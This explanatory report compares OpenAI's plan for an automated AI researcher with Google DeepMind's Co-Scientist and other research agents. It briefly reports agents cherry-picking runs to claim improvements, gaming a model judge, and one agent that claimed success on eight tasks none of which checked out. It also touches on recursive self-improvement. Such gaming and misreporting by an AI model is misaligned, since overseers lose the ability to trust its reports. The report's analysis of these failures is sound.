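# OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher compared with other labs' research-automation programmes

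## What it means to automate research

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put its resources into building an "AI researcher", a fully automated system able to take on large, complex problems by itself. The company called this its "North Star" for the next few years (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, MIT Technology Review).

Other companies have projects with similar names, but these projects do different kinds of work. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist helps scientists with their own questions, Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, covers the whole path from an idea to a finished paper, and Anthropic has agents that study how to train AI models. A system that suggests hypotheses to a biologist and a system that helps to train its own successor have different users and go wrong in different ways, and a date promised for one doesn't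 help predict when the other will be ready. A comparison therefore has to begin with what researchers do and which parts of that work a machine now does.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training enables it to answer questions, write code and work through problems in steps. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when another program lets it act. The model writes a command, the other program carries it out (for example, by running code or searching the web) and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. Engineers call the computation used in this process *test-time compute*, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model.

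The *scaffold* is the program around the model. It supplies the tools, stores what the model will need later and often sets the order of work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a deliberately simple scaffold, built to see how far large language models (LLMs) could get from a research idea to a paper with little code around them. Its six agent modules passed work along through files in a shared folder, from one for the idea to one for the paper's outline. When an experiment failed, a "revision agent" chose whether to change the idea, change the set of hypotheses or ask another model for advice. A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents with different jobs, whose outputs the scaffold combines. The agents are often the same model under different instructions, which matters when one has to check another.

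*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines an autonomous research agent as a system that chooses the next action, in place of a person, within at least one stage of research. A scientist who asks a chatbot a question has automated little by this standard, because the scientist still decides what to do next. The definition is broad enough to include both agents that only propose ideas and agents that write whole papers.

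### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small language model learns better when its training text is ordered from simple to difficult instead of shuffled. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, describes how an agent would handle such a project at the highest level of autonomy in its scheme. The researcher provides the idea, the goal, a measure of success, the constraints and a note of what has already failed, and the agent turns these into a detailed plan.

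For the text-ordering question, the plan might consist of ten training runs, five on sorted text and five on shuffled text, all with the same model size, passages and amount of computation. Each kind of text gets five runs because every run starts from random numbers, determined by a setting called the *seed*, and a single pair of runs could differ by chance alone.

The agent then writes one program that scores each passage for difficulty, perhaps by sentence length and word rarity, and another that feeds the sorted passages to the model. It tests both on a tiny sample, reads the error messages and fixes the bugs. It launches the ten runs, watches the logs and restarts any run that crashes. When the runs finish, it measures each model's error on text that none of the models saw in training.

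When the agent interprets the results, a bad result can start to look like a good one. Suppose the sorted runs average 1 per cent less error than the shuffled runs, but the five shuffled runs differ from one another by 3 per cent. A careful agent reports no clear benefit and proposes either more runs or a different question. A careless agent could still announce an improvement by comparing the best sorted run with the worst shuffled one. Ding and colleagues list this kind of after-the-fact selection among the reasons a finished manuscript may contain no discovery, along with weak baselines, runs that nobody can reproduce and citations that the model invented.

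The agent writes its report, updates its to-do list and repeats the cycle for hours or days. *The Agentic Researcher* also describes a typical failure in which the agent spends too long on an unproductive direction, especially when the person's plan lacked detail. A person or a system still has to review the report at the end.

### Six phases of AI research

At a company that builds frontier models, an experiment like this is a small part of a much larger operation, and "AI does research there" could refer to almost any part of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the work more precisely in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides it into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The paper is named after O\*NET, the standard tool economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer research scientists was too vague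 to help. The first task it lists, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI later applied the taxonomy to its own staff's use of agents. The middle column below follows the company's summary of the phases, and the right-hand column places the text-ordering experiment in each phase.

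| Phase | What it covers | The text-ordering experiment at a large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Does the test deserve computing time that another project also wants? |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | How many runs, and what must stay equal between them? |
| Build | Code and datasets | The scoring program and the sorted text |
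| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Ten training runs, and a repair when a machine fails overnight |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Is a 1 per cent gain more than luck? |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Advice to the team behind the next large model on whether to adopt the change |

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person approves the output. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list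 of human tasks would not cover.

OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced by phase and task. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. The volume of text is a poor measure of importance, since one paragraph on which experiment to drop may matter more than ten thousand lines of code. However, OpenAI also says outright that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

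Agents' success also varies by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November that its agents succeed at 79 per cent of work monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of work writing the code that serves models to users. Writing that code is engineering, so the agents' weaknesses are not limited to creative work.

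*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, reports a comparable exercise by a different team. Nine of the project's core contributors rated the AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of work on a five-level scale. They put running experiments and deploying models at level 4, at which the AI plans and iterates within objectives that people set, and designing model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2. The high rating for deployment may well be compatible with the poor results of OpenAI's agents on what looks like similar work, because the contributors rated how independently the AI worked and explicitly left aside the quality of its output. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that statements about a system's autonomy should be kept separate from statements about its capability, its reliability and the importance of its findings.

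### What checks the result

How long an agent can usefully work alone depends heavily on its *verifier*, the program, laboratory experiment or human reviewer that checks its results.

Mathematics has the best verifiers. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, often within seconds, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Much of programming can be checked in a similar way, by running a new program against a set of tests. When checking is this fast, a system can generate thousands of candidates and discard nearly all of them. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that methods of this kind have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

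Even a good test shows only that a program behaves as the test requires, and a scientific claim usually goes further. In the text-ordering experiment, all the code could pass its tests and the comparison would still be worthless if the sorted runs got more computation.

Testing ideas is far slower in biology. To test whether a compound will stop a disease, researchers have to grow cells, dose them, wait and measure the results, which takes weeks before anyone considers a patient. Fang and colleagues describe each such test as slow, costly and only partly informative. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses gains little from generating a thousand in an afternoon. Physical experiments can also leave results in dispute. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned the method used to identify what it had made.

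The worth of a research direction is even harder to check. Whether a lab should have spent three years studying the order of training text depends on what the work led to and what the same people would have found if they had worked on something else. Judging that may take years, and reasonable researchers may never agree. Choosing a direction belongs to the "decide" phase of the taxonomy, where OpenAI's agents produce least.

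Using a language model to judge research is quick and works up to a point. Ding and colleagues cite work in which a strong model agreed with human preferences about 80 per cent of the time. They also cite evidence that a model gives higher marks to text it recognises as its own, an effect that tracks how predictable the wording is to that model. Because models are trained to produce wording they can predict well, an agent that revises a paper to score well with a closely related model can raise the score without improving the result. Adding more agents does not solve this, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses and can confidently agree on a wrong answer after debating it. In one audit that the survey describes, an agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but independent checks confirmed none of them.

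The evidence outsiders would need is often missing too. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, most of them for computational research. Code had been released for 83 per cent of them, but the seeds or execution records that let someone else reproduce a run had been released for only 38 per cent. Nine of the systems fed results back into new experiments. Only one of those nine had outside validation within that cycle, and it predates language-model agents.

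### Automated science and automated AI research

Automated science predates language models. Two decades ago, the Robot Scientist project combined forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting results in a single automatic loop for yeast genetics. Its successor, Adam, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Such projects seek knowledge about the world, such as what a gene does or which material conducts. When they succeed, they advance biology or chemistry but leave the machine itself unchanged.

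Automated AI research is automated research on AI systems themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, for example, describes agents built at Anthropic that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The experiments run on computers, so no step has to wait for a physical process such as growing a cell culture. The product may be a better AI system, which can then do the next round of research. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement* (RSI).

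Recursive self-improvement is why AI companies treat automating their own work as more than a way to save labour. The Information reported that many researchers believe the first lab to achieve it could accelerate so much that others would struggle to catch up. Epoch AI adds that this acceleration might start well before AI does all of the research, because partial help already speeds up the work.

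Partial automation may not lead straight to runaway speed, because people still do the remaining work at their old pace. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the steps must happen in sequence, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If agents do 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if they did that 80 per cent instantly, it would go only 5 times faster. OpenAI likewise says that the tasks that resist automation will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that the supply of computing power is a further limit. The argument weakens if *p* keeps rising, which is what a programme for a *fully* automated researcher aims to achieve. OpenAI also says that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

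### Questions for the comparison

The same few questions apply to each programme, starting with which problems it is meant to solve. A system for mathematics has a verifier that a system for medicine lacks, and a system for AI research may change its own successors. Another question is which phases of research the system covers, since a tool that runs experiments very well may be no help in choosing them.

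How much of the research a system does is a separate question from who decides what to study. OpenAI's first milestone is an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, whereas Fortune (2026) describes the later AI researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. Some arrangements fall in between, with people choosing the field and the system choosing the questions within it.

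A target date means little unless the lab defines what it plans to build, because an assistant for researchers by 2028 is a different promise from a replacement for them. The evidence for each claim also matters. Announcements cite a company's count of its own agents' successes, a favourable score from an automated reviewer and a result reproduced by an independent laboratory as proof of progress, but these deserve very different amounts of trust.

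## OpenAI's plan for a general AI researcher

OpenAI's plan has two milestones. The company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, a system that could take over well-defined research tasks from a person. By March 2028 it wants an automated AI researcher, which would work alone for much longer and toward much less precisely defined goals. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first milestone and kept its target date for the second.

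OpenAI has not changed either date since first giving them in October 2025, but it has considerably changed its description of the system due in 2028. Some of the confusion comes from the name "automated AI researcher", which OpenAI has used for both automated science in general and automated research on AI. A lab could automate AI research without coming close to automating science in general.

### From a podcast to two dates

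In September 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed the company's new GPT-5 model on the podcast of a16z, a venture capital firm. In the episode, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), the interviewers asked about OpenAI's research plans for the next one to five years. Pachocki and Chen said the main target was "producing an automated researcher", which they explained as automating the discovery of new ideas. OpenAI had not yet set dates for this goal. The two thought a lot about automating their own work, machine-learning research, but that could get "a little bit self-referential", so they also had other sciences in mind.

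One reason for this was that models were already scoring close to the maximum on OpenAI's usual tests, so a rise from 96 to 98 per cent no longer meant much. Another was that newer training methods could make a model expert in one chosen domain without making it much better at anything else, so a high score had become weaker evidence of general ability. The two men wanted to measure discoveries and economically relevant work instead.

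A month later, in a livestream on 28 October, the day OpenAI announced its new corporate structure, Pachocki made the company's internal research goals public (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI hoped to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of computation. It hoped to have "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028 that could deliver larger research projects autonomously.

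Pachocki gave the two dates while discussing how automation would affect OpenAI's own work, just after talking about how AI might speed up science as a whole. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the intern as a way to accelerate "human scientific research", but Pachocki had promised only that it would speed up the researchers at OpenAI.

Pachocki said that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably", and he called the two milestones plausible. In a recap on X, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he wrote "We may totally fail at this goal". He also described a plan to use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run large models.

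Altman set a date for an automated researcher rather than for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because he thought the term AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work, had become hopelessly overloaded. He said it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". OpenAI has since defined the intern fairly well and the researcher only loosely.

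Heaven's March 2026 interview with Pachocki for MIT Technology Review gave the broadest description of the plan. It described the intern as a system that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself. The 2028 system was now described as a multi-agent system for problems too large or complex for people to cope with. These problems might come from mathematics and physics, where it could produce new proofs or conjectures, or from biology, chemistry, business or policy. In theory, users could give it any problem that can be expressed in text, code or a whiteboard sketch.

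"North Star", the phrase that the article made popular, is OpenAI's term for a guiding goal, and people there use it quite freely. In April, Pachocki applied it to mathematics benchmarks in a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). By September there were three North Stars. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) placed the automated AI researcher within the first, which is about getting through the next period of AI progress. The second is to deliver the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth, and the third is to give each person an AGI of their own.

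### Why OpenAI expects a general model to become a researcher

OpenAI is betting that a general model will become a researcher as it improves and as people let it run for longer. An alternative would be to build a separate system for each field, such as chemistry or mathematics.

Pachocki measures progress by what he calls the *time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can do. In September 2025 he and Chen put it at one to five hours. In October he said it was about five hours, citing contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition in which the models were matching the best human entrants. Altman described the progress so far as a move from five-second to five-minute to five-hour tasks, and wondered what a five-year task would look like. If the horizon keeps growing, it must eventually cover a research project,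 and Pachocki's other arguments are reasons to think it will keep growing.

One reason is that better models can work on a problem for longer, even without being trained to. Pachocki's example for Heaven was the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2020 and 2023. Simple arithmetic helps explain the improvement. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. If the error rate falls to one step in a thousand, it will finish the same task 90 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step task about 37 per cent of the time. Small gains in reliability, which might barely show on a test of short questions, can greatly increase the length of task a model can handle.

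That calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal. *Reasoning models*, which first appeared in 2024, weaken the assumption. They write out their working before they answer, and they can abandon an approach that fails and try another, as researchers do for much of the day. Reasoning also gives OpenAI something new to scale up, test-time compute. In the October livestream Pachocki said that there were "orders and orders of magnitude to go" in how long a model could think about one problem. He thought it would be reasonable to use entire data centres for a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI had by then committed to about 1.4 trillion dollars of infrastructure, though the same machines would also run most of what the livestream covered, including ChatGPT.

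OpenAI also trains its models directly for long tasks, using *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and the training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Hard problems from mathematics and coding contests suit this method because a program can often mark the answer, however difficult the problem is. Besides recalling techniques, the model has to split each problem into subtasks, keep track of them and combine the results. Heaven reports that OpenAI cares more about developing these habits than about winning contests.

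For some years, mathematics was OpenAI's main measure of whether its models' reasoning was improving. Pachocki told Unsupervised Learning that the gap had been obvious, because the models at first could not solve simple problems, and later could solve those but not International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Once the models reached that level and started on research mathematics, he cared less about their scores and more about whether the next models would be useful, above all for research. He still expected some mathematical ability to transfer to other research, and pointed out that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained in mathematics or other theoretical fields.

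OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, as an app in January 2026. Pachocki told Heaven to think of it as a very early version of the AI researcher. By March 2026, AI was completing experiments over a weekend that would once have taken him a week to code. A year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he had been typing all his code into the text editor Vim without even using autocomplete.

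A month later he said that OpenAI used Codex for most of its actual coding. He expected the later systems to come from "a pretty continual evolution" of the tool, with more autonomy, longer runs and more computation. The Information had suggested in October that OpenAI was investing heavily in coding partly because a model that codes well can run experiments and take over other parts of a researcher's job.

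Some of the remaining work is mundane, such as giving models the access that a new human employee would also need. In the longer transcript of the April interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), Pachocki asks whether models can get at the files, context and infrastructure that a job requires.

### From code to everything else

The last step is the claim that what works for code will work for other problems. Pachocki argues that as tasks get longer, there is less difference between those a program can check, such as a proof, and those that need judgement, such as a legal strategy. If a well-defined mathematical problem takes a year to solve, everyone will recognise the solution, but nothing in the problem determines what to do on the first day. The person solving it has to choose an approach, notice whether it is working and decide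 when to give it up, much as a lawyer or a biologist does with an open-ended problem. On this view, a model that learns to judge its own partial progress on long mathematical problems would have learned most of what it needs for open-ended ones.

The argument shows that two kinds of task are hard for the same reason, but not that OpenAI's training overcomes the difficulty. If the training fails, both long mathematical projects and open-ended biology will stay out of reach. Pachocki called the extension to general domains a research challenge but was optimistic about it. His September 2026 essay gives some grounds for doubt, since he writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than hard-to-quantify ones. Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, also treated the step beyond coding as an open question when he spoke to Heaven.

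Ordinary programming already provides a partial test of whether training on checkable problems helps with other work. Contest programs either pass or fail, but Pachocki says in The Transcript Desk's version of the interview that most programming is judged by whether the abstractions are right and the code handles odd cases. No automatic checker can settle whether the abstractions are right. Codex became useful for such work anyway, which suggests that the benefits of the training extend at least a little beyond checkable problems. Pachocki also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had contributed some minor but "quite impactful" ideas to the company's research, though this was still very small compared with what he expected.

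The argument may not apply equally to every field. Code gives quick feedback, even if incomplete, when a program crashes or runs too slowly, while a policy proposal may give none for years. Pachocki accepts that a model meant to do medical research will have to learn about the physical world, perhaps by conducting experiments, and that somebody must build the connection between the two. Of the six fields that Heaven listed in March, mathematics fits the argument best and policy worst.

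Pachocki told Heaven that he did not expect to have systems by 2028 that are as smart as people in all ways. This matters little to the plan, since a system may still find better training methods without matching people in everything. A more serious limit is that he would not let the models of March 2026 "take the reins and design the whole thing", as The Decoder quotes him on complex systems. Designing such systems is a good part of what senior researchers at an AI company do, so a machine that runs every experiment but leaves the design to somebody else is closer to the intern than to the researcher.

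### Where the intern ends and the researcher begins

When asked in April how OpenAI would know it had an intern, Pachocki gave two tests: how long the system works mostly by itself, and "the specificity of the task that has to be given". An intern can carry out a particular technical idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently. A full researcher could take an instruction like "go solve alignment", where *alignment* means getting AI systems to act as people intend. He didn't expect to have such a system in 2026, but said "we might get there at some point". He thought OpenAI already had the pieces for the intern and mostly needed to put them together.

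In the text-ordering experiment, an intern is given the hypothesis that sorted text helps, the size of the model and perhaps the number of runs. Its job is mostly to build, run and analyse the experiment. A researcher is told to make training more efficient, so it also has to decide what to test. It might never think of sorting the text, or it might think of it and decide that the ten runs would be better spent on something else.

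A system might pass the test of duration long before it passes the test of vagueness. Translating a very large program into another programming language is a long but precise task, whereas choosing the more promising of two research ideas takes an afternoon and can be very vague. Pachocki seems to expect systems to improve on both tests together, which follows from his view that long tasks are open-ended anyway.

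OpenAI's statements also use two different measures of time. The time horizon of October 2025 counts how long a task would take a person, as does the description of the intern in Heaven's article, a system for tasks "that would take a person a few days". The test that Pachocki gave in April counts how long the machine works without help. An agent that does a week's coding in a weekend has a horizon of a week on the first measure and two days on the second. An agent that spends three days on an hour's work does well on the second measure but badly on the first. A claim such as Pachocki's, in The Transcript Desk's transcript, that models able to work autonomously "for a couple of days" are not far off therefore means little unless one knows how long the same work would take a person.

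When the interviewer asked what skills people would need to supervise such runs, Pachocki said that someone who wants to build something larger still has to supervise, with an overall vision of which pieces fit together. He sees this need as the difference between working with an intern and working with a truly autonomous researcher.

In September 2026 OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and announced that by its own measurements it had one. This definition is easier to satisfy than the description in MIT Technology Review in March, in which the intern worked on its problems "by itself". It requires only some of the tasks to be that long, so tasks of a few hours could make up most of the intern's work. It also gives no success rate, so a system that completes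 one three-day task in five could arguably meet it despite failing at most of them. OpenAI published figures on success and human intervention alongside the claim, but it never said in advance what figure would count as failure.

OpenAI has defined the researcher even more loosely than the intern. It has never said how long a project the 2028 system should be able to handle, and the difficulty of the target depends on that length. If the horizon was five hours in October 2025, as Pachocki said, and "a few days" means three working days, or 24 hours, then reaching the intern took a little over two doublings in about ten months. If a "larger research project" is a month of one person's work, say 160 hours, the horizon has to double slightly less than three more times in the eighteen months to March 2028, so OpenAI could meet the date even if progress slowed. If it is a year's work, around 1,900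 hours, the horizon has to double more than six times, or about once every three months. These estimates are rough because five hours of contest problems are not equivalent to five hours of real research. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out either project length, so the date could be cautious or extremely ambitious.

### How the wording changed

Altman and Pachocki (2026) restated the plan in writing in June 2026, in *Built for broad benefit*. They made the automated AI researcher the first of OpenAI's three main goals and described it as a system that can "accelerate and increasingly automate the research process itself". They expected that by March 2028 OpenAI "may" have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with its staff. Three months later, OpenAI described the aim as a researcher that can "work under human supervision" to advance alignment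 and deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

| Date and source | Field of research | How much the system does, and what people do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, a16z | New ideas generally, with machine learning most in mind | It automates discovery |
| October 2025, OpenAI | OpenAI's own research, against a background of faster science | It is "fully automated" and delivers larger projects autonomously; people keep the high-level goals |
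| March 2026, Heaven | Mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, business and policy | It is fully automated; people are "in charge and setting the goals" |
| June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | The research process, and OpenAI's research in particular | It does "a significant fraction", in tandem with staff |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Deep learning and alignment | It works "under human supervision" |

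The AI researcher's planned scope has narrowed since March, when it was described as including biology and policy. The June list of goals put faster scientific progress under a separate goal, accelerating the economy, and its entry for the AI researcher mentioned OpenAI's research and alignment. By September, the definition covered only AI research.

The difference in audience could explain this. A magazine's readers want to know what such a system could do for the world, whereas a post about how OpenAI's staff use agents will naturally discuss their research. Heaven's article also presented the fields as things the system *might* work on, not as scheduled work. And OpenAI hasn't dropped the general ambition. It still mentions models that improve human welfare in the September post, and a system that had mastered machine-learning research might well be applied to chemistry afterwards.

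Still, I doubt that the audience explains all of it. Pachocki writes in the September essay that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with extra effort, but doesn't make this a priority because of the urgency it feels about recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. That choice is far more natural for a company that wants to automate its own laboratory and expects the other sciences to follow than for one whose first concern is a general scientist.

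OpenAI has also changed its description of people's role, though less than the wording suggests. It used the phrase "fully automated" in October and March but left it out of its June and September definitions. Pachocki had already said in the October livestream that humans would still choose which goals to pursue, and he said much the same in March. OpenAI has since added a role for people during the research itself, working alongside the system or overseeing it. Altman and Pachocki said that entirely automating everything would be "unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous".

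Not all outsiders read the plan this way. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), in Fortune, describes a system that could set its own research questions. Nothing in OpenAI's definition goes that far, though people could still supervise such a system by choosing the field and approving the results.

The June wording would also be much easier to satisfy. If agents did half of OpenAI's research in March 2028 and people did the other half at their present speed, the company could fairly say that its June expectation had come true, since half is a significant fraction. But it would have missed its October 2025 goal of a fully automated researcher, and the human half could still limit research to twice its present speed.

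## Google DeepMind's systems that work with scientists

Google DeepMind built its best-known research agent, Co-Scientist, for other people's laboratories. A scientist gives the system a research question, and it spends a long time (two days in one well-known case) generating and comparing hypotheses. It then returns a ranked list, and the scientist decides what to test. *Co-Scientist* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement accompanying the system's publication in Nature on 19 May, describes it as "a partner in research, not a replacement for scientific or clinical expertise".

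Co-Scientist leaves people to choose the question and do the experiments, whereas OpenAI is working towards a system that does most of the research. Google also has agents that search for better computer programs with very little human help, and it has used some of these programs in training its own models.

### The case for a partner

Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay *Conjecture Machines*, based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues for this division of work. Agents can now generate plenty of ideas fairly cheaply, but laboratory tests are still slow and expensive. Language models also still make things up. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leads, says in the essay that one invented claim on page ten of an output can invalidate the whole output, and that it can take an expert to spot it.

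This argument is a little awkward for a machine that produces hypotheses, because the essay concedes that most scientists have plenty of ideas and struggle mainly to know which to pursue. If so, a longer list of ideas helps only if it is ranked well. Suppose a laboratory can test only five of a thousand candidate drugs, and fifty of the thousand would work. Five picked at random will include at least one working drug about one time in four. If 40 per cent of the drugs at the top of a ranked list work, testing five of those will find two on average. Most of Co-Scientist's value to a scientist therefore depends on its ranking.

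### Six agents and a supervisor

Google first presented Co-Scientist in a preprint in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes a version with six specialised agents and a supervisor that coordinates them. The six agents all use Google's Gemini model, each with different instructions.

If a scientist asks for an existing drug that might treat ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, the *Generation agent* searches the web, reads papers and drafts hypotheses. It uses methods such as simulating a debate between experts or listing intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they proved true.

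The *Reflection agent* reviews each draft hypothesis. It first does a quick review, without searching, to discard the obviously flawed ones. A full review then checks the rest against the literature. A deeper review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each one separately, out of context, so that the agent doesn't overlook a weak step because the overall story is persuasive. A wrong assumption doesn't always rule out the hypothesis, because the agent also considers whether the idea depends on it.

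The *Ranking agent* runs the tournament that ranks the hypotheses. The *Proximity agent* measures how similar they are, so the system can remove duplicates and match similar hypotheses against each other. The *Evolution agent* combines or simplifies the leading hypotheses, or deliberately moves away from them. Each new version enters the tournament as a separate hypothesis and has to win its own matches. The agent never overwrites the original, so a bad revision can't damage it.

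The *Meta-review agent* looks for patterns across all the reviews and debates. In Gottweis and colleagues' ALS example, perhaps 90 per cent of individual reviews mention that a proposed drug can't get from the blood into the brain. The agent adds this point to the reviewers' instructions so that they check for it in every later review. At the end, it writes the scientist an overview of the best hypotheses.

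The supervisor keeps statistics on the tournament and uses them to allocate computation. For example, if revised hypotheses are doing better than new ones, it can give the Evolution agent more work. While the system runs, the scientist can change the goal, review a hypothesis or add one of their own.

### How the tournament works

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method devised for ranking chess players. Every hypothesis starts at 1200 points. The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time, using a simulated debate of several turns for highly ranked hypotheses and a single comparison for the rest. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating.

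If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

Suppose A has 1400 points and B has 1200. The exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.32, and A's expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. B's is 0.24. After the match, each hypothesis gains *K* × (actual score − expected score), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and *K* controls how fast ratings move. With *K* = 32, if B wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, so B rises to 1224 and A drops to 1376. If A wins, it gains only about 8 points.

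This kind of rating predicts how often a hypothesis will beat the others in its tournament when a Gemini model is the judge, not how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Even if every hypothesis in a tournament is false, one will finish first, and a rating of 1400 there would mean something quite different from 1400 in a tournament of strong hypotheses. Natarajan would like systems to report how confident they are, as Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold does for each part of a prediction. The July essay calls this an unsolved problem for open-ended scientific reasoning.

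### Do the ratings track quality?

Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, most of them biomedical, and divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups by when the system produced them. Later groups had higher ratings, with no sign of levelling off. But the Evolution agent builds on earlier winners, and the Meta-review agent gives the other agents feedback on what won debates, so the hypotheses would probably have scored better with the judge even if they had become no truer. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are automatic and not based on independent ground truth.

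A small blind test with human experts is better evidence. The experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 research goals they had written themselves. Co-Scientist came first, and the order broadly matched the Elo ratings, but its average rank was 2.36, barely better than the average of 2.5 across all four systems. The experts gave Co-Scientist 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

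The bias towards a model's own wording that Ding and colleagues describe might also lead a Gemini judge to favour text by Gemini. To check, the team had four models, two of them from OpenAI, judge the outputs for 15 goals, and all four preferred Co-Scientist's. That makes this bias a less likely explanation, although all four judges could still favour hypotheses that merely sound scientific.

GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with known answers, allows a more direct test of the Reflection agent. The agent's scores ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model even then, but the result suggests that its reviews were weak at telling true claims from false ones. It was much better at recognising old ideas when it could search. It rated the novelty of already published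 ideas at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, then among the newest reasoning models, were also in the comparison and got competitive ratings with much less computation than Co-Scientist. If a single model can nearly match Co-Scientist's team of seven agents, the next one might overtake it, which is roughly OpenAI's bet. Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to improve Co-Scientist too, since it can run on any of them. *Conjecture Machines* is more cautious about scaffolds in general and says that early ones often transferred poorly to later models. All the results in the Nature paper come from Gemini 2.0, which was over a year old when the paper appeared.

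### Leukaemia

The paper's laboratory tests can show whether some of Co-Scientist's ideas work. They provide little evidence of how well it ranks them, because the researchers tested hypotheses from the top of the list but none from the bottom for comparison.

The largest of them was a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The team gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists then selected five drugs from its 30 top-ranked ideas for AML, favouring those that act on several relevant processes in the cell and already had some supporting evidence. The laboratory tested them on leukaemia cells grown in dishes. Three reduced the cells' survival and the other two had little effect.

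Binimetinib, a skin-cancer drug, was the most potent. As little as 2 nanomolar, a very low concentration, halved the growth of three of the four leukaemia cell lines, while the non-leukaemia control line required a far higher concentration. An earlier phase II trial had already tested the drug alone in heavily treated AML patients, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist's new proposal was to use it earlier in treatment and without first testing the patient's tumour for particular mutations.

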